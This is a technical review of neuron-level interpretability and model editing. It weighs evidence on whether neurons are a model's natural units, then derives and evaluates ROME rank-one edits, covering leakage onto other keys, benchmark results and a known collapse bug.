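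An edit that changes a behaviour more than editing random neurons does isn't necessarily specific to that behaviour. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a few "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a whole model collapse, while removing random neurons or those with the largest weights does far less harm. Removing a keystone neuron would disrupt almost any behaviour more than removing random neurons would, so an editor also has to test unrelated tasks. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this problem when editing a model's personality. Neurons linked to personality traits also serve general knowledge, and earlier methods, which changed many neurons at once, had made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

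## Whether neurons are a model's natural units

Neuron edits have a mixed record, and whether they can do better depends partly on whether neurons are natural units of the model. For years, most interpretability researchers treated a single neuron as a mix of unrelated things and looked for better units. In late 2026, several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

Discussions of whether neurons are a model's natural units mix up three claims. The first is that a short phrase can describe what makes a neuron fire or what it adds to the residual stream. The second is that activity is sparse, meaning that few neurons matter on any one token. The third is that changing a few neurons can change one behaviour and little else. Neuron edits depend on the third claim, but most of the new evidence is about the first two.

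### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even less promising as natural units. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored zero, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, an automated project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

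Superposition offered an explanation for why unrelated features share neurons. A network with too few neurons to give each feature its own could represent several features with the same neurons. Many ways of assigning features to neurons would work about equally well, so the choice of which features share a neuron would be close to arbitrary. This is the worst case for an editor, because changing a neuron would have unpredictable side effects.

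Some of the evidence from toy models bears only indirectly on neurons. In the model that arranged five features like the corners of a pentagon, the narrow layer was linear, so it had no privileged basis and was more like the residual stream than the hidden layer of an MLP. The same is true of a larger version with 400 features and 30 dimensions, although *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account, calls those dimensions neurons. Elhage and colleagues did find polysemantic neurons in small networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. This makes superposition a plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons in language models, but it doesn't show how much of their polysemanticity comes from superposition.

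A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition either. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda on the difference. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic because the features don't lie along the neurons' axes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, each stored coordinate responds to both f and g, although there are no more features than dimensions.

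Some direct comparisons also favoured other units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scored 100 neurons in each of several small language models on an automated interpretability test where guessing gives 0.5. Neurons in ordinary models averaged between 0.565 and 0.667, while those in a model built to keep only the strongest few neurons active averaged 0.866. The interpretability of neurons therefore depends heavily on the architecture.

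### Interference between weights

Superposition should also be visible in the weights. If a network passes many features through a narrow residual stream, some features will affect each other only because their directions overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such effects in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional stream. They replaced its MLP neurons with the features of a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input using a large dictionary of features, few of them active at once. They then calculated the model's virtual weights, which are the direct effects of one unit on another through the stream. If one unit writes the vector w and another reads along r, the virtual weight between them is r·w.

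In the main example, the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss, its average prediction error, rises when they remove the weight. Effectiveness is an estimate of how far the removal shifts the output probabilities:

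effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to the score of every token, and the variance is computed with the model's probabilities p. Even a large weight therefore has little effect if it raises the score of a token to which the model assigns almost no probability. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

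Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by just under 0.1 nats. But there were about 331 million virtual weights in total, and nearly half of a random sample helped the model on average. Even by a strict count, there were more helpful virtual weights than the transformer has parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in this basis, and they suspect that a better basis would help more than a better way of scoring weights.

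This is good evidence that the residual stream is crowded. It is much weaker evidence about neurons, because the path from "IN" to "utions" bypasses the MLP, and the study assumed that neurons were polysemantic without testing it. The study does identify a difficulty for editors, who cannot remove one virtual weight from the original model without changing others. The direct path has about 16.8 million virtual weights between the 4,096 tokens, and all of them come from about 2.1 million stored numbers.

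### The argument that the famous examples were misread

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, for later neurons to read back out. But Cammarata says that nothing reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape.

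Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much of this early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

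He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

A neuron in a gated MLP can have a positive or negative activation, and each sign is one pole of the neuron. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds the opposite of its usual vector. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have "one main job", about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

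The InceptionV1 experiment is the strongest part of this case because it changes the architecture while keeping size and data fixed. It doesn't show that the result extends to language models, which have far more to represent. The figures for Qwen3-32B come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

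Even if he is right, recursive generalization makes an edit's side effects more predictable but doesn't remove them. He describes a Titanic neuron that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Zeroing its column would affect those subjects too. An editor who wants to change one fact about the Titanic and keep the rest needs a narrower edit.

### Sparsity, description and prediction

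In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Their sparsity test keeps the most strongly activated neurons in each layer on each token and sets the rest to zero. When it kept only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%), the loss rose by 2.9%. The weaker activations therefore matter little for predicting ordinary text. But the 320 neurons differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that one could delete the other 92% from the model.

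Their second test measures how many different roles a neuron has. They traced, in many contexts, which earlier neurons drive each neuron's activation and which later ones use its output. They then clustered these small circuits and called each cluster a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

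Clustering might find a few neat modes along any direction, so a tidy result like this could come from the method. As a control, Tigges and colleagues include a set of random directions in the hidden layer with the mode analysis. Each random direction mixes thousands of neurons, so if these directions had equally neat modes, the result would be no reason to prefer neurons as a basis.

For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A second model, given only the description, then had to predict the neuron's behaviour:

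- **Detection.** The model distinguished passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The model predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. Using these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be undone.
- **Writing.** The model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

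Detection against random text is an easy test. The description "mentions of American states" would probably do well for the Colorado neuron, although it misses most of what is specific to that neuron. Simulation is more demanding because it weights errors by their effect on the model's output. But it covers only strong activations, whereas a change to a neuron's column takes effect whenever the neuron is active, even weakly.

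Trained dictionaries offer another way to check whether neurons are natural units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders. A transcoder's features don't have to line up with neurons, but many did, both in the direction they read and in the direction they write. These matching features were a minority of each dictionary but made up over half of all feature activations in the late layers of most models. In early layers, few features matched. The matching features also tended to recur across training runs more than other features did. Some of this match is expected, because the output that a transcoder learns to copy is a sum of the neurons' vectors.

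Shabalin and Piotrowski also found limits to how specific neurons are. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when judged by examples from the whole range of activations. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they looked for the unit that best detected the phrase and checked what made that unit fire most strongly. The best transcoder unit fired most strongly on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%. An editor who wants to change how a model treats a particular phrase will therefore rarely find a neuron specific to it.

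### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most descriptions of neurons start from the inputs that make them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at a neuron's output column, w, which is the same whatever makes the neuron fire. They used this to re-examine three objections to treating neurons as a model's natural units: that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that a concept's representation can change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

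To interpret w, they used the J-lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the calculation. One nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ, records how the stream at the final layer changes, and averages over many prompts and positions. The result is a matrix J_ℓ. Multiplying by the model's output matrix U turns a neuron's vector into a score for each token:

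scores = U J_ℓ w

High scores show which words the neuron typically makes more likely. Because J_ℓ is an average, the effect on any one prompt may differ.

On the first objection, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Their example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has a single function, which an automated description of its inputs did not include.

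This changes the objection more than it refutes it, because the neuron still fires on unrelated inputs, which was the original complaint. The inputs matter as much as the output to someone editing the weights, because zeroing the neuron's column would weaken the model's recall of both the Gospel's author and the software.

On the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is useful for editing, since a vector that promotes a certain answer from one layer may also promote it from another.

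The result most relevant to editing is that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. One can follow how the model arrives at an answer without finding a single place where a small edit would change it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with trained tools. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they output, with no extra training. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors were also tested for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour,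 and worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. This confirms that a neuron's output has a usable meaning. It doesn't show that changing the neuron itself would work as well, because the neuron's input weights determine when it fires, whereas someone steering a model chooses when to add the vector and how strongly.

### Other models and other text

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%.

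In all four families of dense models, those without experts, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
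| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The falling share of active neurons supports the claim that activity is sparse, but the rising number of them matters more to someone who has to read or edit them, and 286,000 per token is still a large number.

inneratom-ai also question how far the original 7.8% generalises. Tigges and colleagues left intact the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Once one counts its neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings that down to 12%, which is still sparse.

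Neurons in experts look unusually selective when measured only on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also tried grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So some of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. None of this tests Cammarata's 90% estimate, for which they plan a separate study.

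A different reply concerns the text researchers use to test neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations and tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. The post recommends tests on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks.

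The post has no experiments, but Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. An edit applies to every input the model later receives, including kinds of text that nobody used to describe the neuron. A description that holds on ordinary web pages could therefore miss side effects that appear only on unusual prompts.

### Why readable neurons do not guarantee a small edit

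Suppose that a model gives the right answer because its score exceeds that of a wrong answer by a margin m, and that the neurons of one layer supply the whole margin:

m = Σ_j a_j (w_j · r)

As before, a_j and w_j are the activation and output column of neuron j, and r is the direction that raises the right answer's score relative to the wrong one. Suppose the layer has 4,096 neurons, of which 200 are active, and each active neuron contributes a_j(w_j · r) = m/200 to the margin m. Suppose also that each has a clear description, such as "African cities" or "seats of government". The active neurons are then all readable and make up less than 5% of the layer, but zeroing ten of them removes only 5% of the margin. An editor would have to zero all 200 to eliminate it.

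The editor could instead add a new vector to one of the 200 columns, large enough to outweigh the other neurons. This would change the answer through a single neuron, but the edit would add the same vector wherever that neuron fires. With the "African cities" neuron, it would also affect questions about Nairobi and Lagos. Editability therefore requires that a few neurons produce most of the effect and that other behaviours don't depend on them. Neurons can have clear descriptions and sparse activity without meeting either condition.

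An example from Cammarata's essay seems to show that removing a few neurons can be enough to change a model's answer. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a particular group of 18 neurons makes it answer "Simba" and reduces the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and his own groups of 12 neurons, so he could test all 4,096 subsets of each group. His questions had two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. At the last token of the prompt, he replaced the 12 activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. This made the models prefer the intermediate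 answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random neurons never did.

For *The Lion King*, four to eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Finding a set of neurons that changes an answer therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on that set in particular. The groups still worked on rewordings of the same question and had much weaker effects on other questions, which is some evidence of specificity.

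Yavuz also found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that would have misled an editor. Zeroing them reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals also did almost nothing. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that all these answers rely on, with no sign that they carry anything specific to Paris, so zeroing their columns would weaken every such answer.

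The evidence that neurons can be edited is better for grammar. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) nevertheless calls it unsettled whether neurons are a model's natural units, because Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoder features on interpretability measures.

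The broadest search for editable groups of neurons is Shilov, Fel and colleagues' *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), also largely from Goodfire. On each of ten million prompts, they scored neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by activation times gradient to find those that most influenced the prediction. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups of up to 128 neurons.

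They then tested each group on new prompts. Removing the group had to change the model's prediction substantially. Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers also had to change it substantially, since otherwise those layers wouldn't matter to the prediction. Keeping the group while removing the other neurons in those layers had to leave the prediction nearly intact. In the last two tests, they also left in place a few neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

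One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing the group shifted the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means no change. Keeping only those six and four others, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, shifted them by 0.053. But removing any one of the six did almost no damage, because the others could make up for it. Shilov and colleagues describe this as "redundant voting". An editor who tested neurons one at a time could miss the whole group.

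At least one group passed all these tests on 10.3% of new prompts. A pass means only that the group accounts for what one or more layers contribute. On 3.3% of prompts, a group accounted for the contributions of at least twelve of the model's 32 layers. Some prompts may have failed because the search missed the right group, so the true figures could be higher. But the successes that Shilov and colleagues present involve grammar, word endings, formatting, copying, arithmetic and fixed phrases, and none of their 13 main examples is a fact about a person or place.

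These experiments, like Yavuz's, changed activations only at the position where the model was about to answer. A weight edit to the same neurons would act on every token, so its specificity needs a separate test.

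## Rank-one edits of stored associations

Facts about people and places usually involve many neurons, which makes them hard to change by editing a few. A rank-one edit avoids this problem because its trigger can be a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which relies on this property. Most later methods for editing facts either extend ROME or are compared with it.

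### The output matrix as a memory

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to read an MLP block as a store of keys and values. In the per-neuron reading, each neuron's input weights are a key and its output column is the value, so a layer with 6,400 neurons holds 6,400 pairs. In the whole-layer reading, which ROME uses, every possible vector of the layer's hidden activations is a key, and its value is the vector that the output matrix W returns for it.

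A matrix can store associations between key vectors and value vectors. If the keys k₁, k₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors, then multiplying k₁ by W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … gives exactly v₁, because k₁ has no component along the other keys. If there are more keys than dimensions, the keys overlap, and the best choice of W is the one that fits all the pairs with the smallest total squared error. Meng and colleagues treat the output matrix as if training had produced such a fit.

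This description of a matrix fits any linear map. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applied ROME to a language model that has no MLP blocks. Edits to any of three projection matrices worked well over a range of early and middle layers. A successful rank-one edit therefore shows that one can write a fact into a matrix, but not that the model stored the fact there before the edit.

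### ROME step by step

Suppose an editor wants "The capital of Burundi is" to continue with "Gitega".

1. **Choose a token and a layer.** The token is the last one of the subject, "Burundi". For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 with the help of causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and restores internal states one at a time to see which of them bring back the answer.
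2. **Compute the key k.** The editor runs the model on short random texts that end in "Burundi", records the input to W at the last token, and averages. Meng and colleagues used 20 prefixes of five or ten tokens. Without prefixes, their overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
3. **Find the value v.** The editor searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Gitega" when it replaces the MLP's output at "Burundi". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Burundi is a" close to what they were, so that Burundi remains a country. The search takes at most 20 steps of the optimiser Adam and changes no weights.
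4. **Change W** so that it returns v for k and disturbs its other outputs as little as possible.

The edit acts at "Burundi", before the end of the prompt, so attention in later layers has to carry the new information to the position where the model answers. The whole procedure takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

### Deriving the least disturbing change

Let r = v − Wk be the correction that the layer's output needs. The edit D must satisfy Dk = r. Many matrices do, since each row of D has thousands of entries and only one equation to satisfy. ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys q least, measured by the average squared change:

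E|Dq|² = trace(D C Dᵀ), where C = E[qqᵀ]

C is the second moment of ordinary keys. Its entry for neurons i and j is the average product of their activations.

The rows of D can be solved for separately. Let d be row i, written as a column. We want to minimise dᵀCd subject to d·k = rᵢ. Setting the derivative of dᵀCd − 2λ(d·k − rᵢ) to zero gives Cd = λk, so d = λC⁻¹k. The constraint then fixes λ = rᵢ / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Putting the rows together gives ROME's formula:

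D = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is the minimum because the objective is convex. Substituting D back in shows that the remaining disturbance is |r|² / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Meng and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that W was already the least-squares fit to its stored pairs, although language models' output matrices aren't trained by least squares. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) avoids this assumption by stating the goal as preserving the layer's existing outputs, as above.

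### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two hidden units and two outputs. Let W be the identity matrix, k = (1, 1) and v = (2, 1). The correction is then r = (1, 0), so only the first row of W has to change. Suppose also that the first unit is usually more active than the second, with C = diag(4, 1).

Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, so the first row of D is (0.2, 0.8). The edited matrix maps (1, 1) to (2, 1), as required. The expected squared disturbance is 4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² = 0.8.

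If we ignore C and use the identity matrix in its place, the row is (0.5, 0.5), which spreads the change evenly. The disturbance rises to 4 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.5² = 1.25, because more of the edit now depends on the unit that is active all the time. An editor could also change a single neuron's column:

| First row of D | Weights changed | Sum of squared changes | Expected disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
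| (0.2, 0.8), ROME | 2 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5), C ignored | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| (0, 1), second neuron only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), first neuron only | 1 | 1 | 4 |

All four edits produce the same new answer. One changes the fewest weights, another is the smallest in size, and a third causes the least disturbance.

### How much of an edit leaks onto other keys

A rank-one edit writes the same vector r whatever the input, and only the strength varies. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, accordingly describe a ROME edit as a steering vector that a weight change adds to the residual stream. For another key q, the strength is

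s(q) = kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k

This is the share of the edit that leaks onto q. It equals 1 for k itself.

In the example, s(q) = 0.2q₁ + 0.8q₂. The key (1, −1) is perpendicular to k in the ordinary sense, but it receives −0.6 of the edit. The key (4, −1) is only about 59 degrees from k and receives none of it. The edit leaves a key unaffected when that key is perpendicular to k in the geometry that C defines, which gives less weight to directions in which ordinary keys are usually large.

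The formula also shows why rank-one edits can work in a large layer. The average of s² over ordinary keys is 1 / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over ordinary keys is trace(C⁻¹C), which equals the number of hidden units. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 hidden units per layer, so for a subject whose key has the average value, the typical leak onto ordinary text is about 1/√6400, or 1/80, of the edit.

But an average over ordinary text gives little information about the keys nearest to k. For an edit about Burundi's capital, three kinds of key are worth examining.

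Editing a fact about one of Rwanda's neighbours should barely change what the model retrieves with the key for "Rwanda". But the model probably represents the two countries in similar ways, so some of the edit may leak from one to the other. Random test questions would rarely reveal this.

For rewordings of an editing prompt, the editor wants a share close to 1. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared subject keys from 500 editing prompts with those from rewordings. The average cosine similarity fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, and edits in higher layers generalised less well. Cosine similarity is only a rough guide to the leak because it ignores C and can change if the neurons are rescaled.

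**Other facts about Burundi.** *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) points out that the key depends only on the subject and the words before it. In "Burundi's largest city is", the key at "Burundi" can't depend on "largest city", so nearly the whole edit applies to this prompt too. Whether the answer stays "Bujumbura" then depends on whether the later layers ignore r when the question is about size. ROME's formula can't prevent this. Only the choice of v can limit the damage, and the penalty in step 3 protects just one kind of prompt.

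### ROME and the coordinate-change test

The triggers that ROME uses are generic directions in the hidden layer, so one might expect the method to depend heavily on which coordinates describe that layer. It doesn't. Let M be any invertible matrix, and replace every key q with Mq. To keep the function the same, W becomes WM⁻¹. The second moment becomes MCMᵀ, and its inverse is M⁻ᵀC⁻¹M⁻¹. The correction r is unchanged, so ROME's formula gives

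D′ = r (M⁻ᵀC⁻¹M⁻¹Mk)ᵀ / (kᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀC⁻¹M⁻¹Mk) = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀM⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) = DM⁻¹

The edited layer then maps Mq to (WM⁻¹ + DM⁻¹)Mq = (W + D)q, as before. This holds for reordering and rescaling neurons, and for mixing them after the nonlinearity. The leak s(q) doesn't change either.

ROME passes the test because it uses C. If we halve the first unit's activations in the example and double its output column, ROME's new row becomes (0.4, 0.8), which has the same effect on the halved activations as (0.2, 0.8) had on the original ones. The rule that ignores C also gives (0.4, 0.8) in the new coordinates, but it gave (0.5, 0.5) in the old ones, so the rescaling changes its edit. Without C, the rule passes the test only for rotations, reflections and reorderings of the hidden layer.

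ROME does not assume that neurons are natural units. Its formula gives the same edit whether every neuron has one clear meaning or none does.

One step, the search for v, still depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, because it uses Adam, which scales the update to each coordinate separately. In a copy of the model with a rotated residual stream, 20 steps of Adam would generally not end at the rotated v. Plain gradient descent would remove this dependence, at least if the search's other settings were also unaffected by rotation. It is unclear how much the dependence matters in practice.

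ROME relies on three things instead of a neuron basis. The first is the choice of layer and token, which determines what the key can distinguish. The second is the text used to estimate C. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that an editor can't compute C from the keys a layer actually stores, because pretraining is opaque. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia, so ROME chooses the edit that least disturbs Wikipedia-like text, and that edit may disturb computer code or Swahili more. Third, the keys that matter must be nearly perpendicular to k in the geometry of C, which has to be checked empirically for each subject.

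### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Efficacy here only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. Specificity uses other subjects that share the old answer, so for an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the test might ask about the Louvre. These are the scores on 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL, each applied to the original model:

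| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that generalised to rewordings and mostly spared similar subjects. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it scored 99.9 on the edit itself, 99.1 on rewordings and 78.9 on similar subjects. Capped fine-tuning, which limited each weight to a tiny change, generalised poorly, so keeping weight changes small didn't give the right behaviour.

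The poor result for knowledge neurons is weak evidence against the neuron basis itself, because Dai and colleagues developed the method on BERT, and Meng and colleagues ran another group's version on GPT-2 XL with default settings.

The specificity test also covers only facts about other subjects, while the leakage formula predicts the worst problems for other facts about the same subject. Some of the generated text supports this prediction. After an edit to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. They also found that edits work in only one direction, so editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark the model outputs for Seattle.

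An edited fact also seems to work differently from a learned one. Benz and colleagues converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream after each layer into token scores, using the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer. For Elon Musk's birthplace, "South" became the top-scoring token at layer 42. After they edited the birthplace to Germany at layer 17, "Germany" was the top-scoring token by layer 24. This is a single case, but it suggests that the edit adds a strong new signal and leaves the model's usual route to the answer in place.

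### When a single edit wrecks the model

Some single ROME edits ruined the whole model. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced this to a mismatch between the formula and the published code. The code built the trigger from the key averaged over prefixes, but elsewhere, including in the denominator, it used k₀, the key computed without prefixes.

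Using two keys is dangerous because it changes the denominator in the leakage formula from kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive and, for typical keys, large, to kᵀC⁻¹k₀, which can be close to zero. If a correct edit would have reached k₀ at only a thousandth of its full strength, the code makes the edit a thousand times too strong for everything that resembles k.

This happens when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, where k₀ is computed without any preceding context and differs from the keys computed after prefixes. Benz and colleagues reproduced it with new examples. Editing "China is located on the continent of" to continue with "Antarctica" raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity about fiftyfold, and the denominator was off by three orders of magnitude. Edits with a two-word subject at the start, or with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt, did not cause this damage.

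Using the same key throughout fixes the problem. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, the highest perplexity among the edits that had ruined GPT-2 XL fell from 26,085 to 71, about the same as after normal edits. But by the formula, a correct edit barely changes the output for k₀ if k₀ is far from the averaged key, so the new answer may not appear when the prompt begins with the subject.

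### Gradients are outer products too

Ordinary training also produces rank-one changes when it learns from a single token. If a layer computes y = Wk and the loss is L, then

∂L/∂W = δkᵀ, where δ = ∂L/∂y

One step of gradient descent with step size η adds D = −ηδkᵀ. This is a rank-one edit with k as its trigger, and its leak onto another key q is (k·q)/(k·k), the same as ROME's when C is the identity. For a longer text, the gradient is a sum of products δkᵀ, one for each token.

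This form shows why gradient descent is equivariant under rotations. If a rotation Q takes k to Qk, the gradient δkᵀ becomes δkᵀQᵀ, which is the old gradient in the new coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) gives the general proof.

Singh proves that any update rule that uses only the current gradient G and respects rotations must have the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is a matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. For one token, the update is (Hδ)kᵀ, so the rule can change what the edit writes and how strongly, but its trigger has to be k. ROME's trigger, C⁻¹k, requires information about other keys, which a single gradient doesn't contain.

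Adam departs from this pattern at its first step, which moves in the direction of the gradient's signs, as *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) notes. For one token, the change is −η sign(δ) sign(k)ᵀ. This is still a rank-one edit, but a barely active neuron counts as much in the trigger as a very active one.

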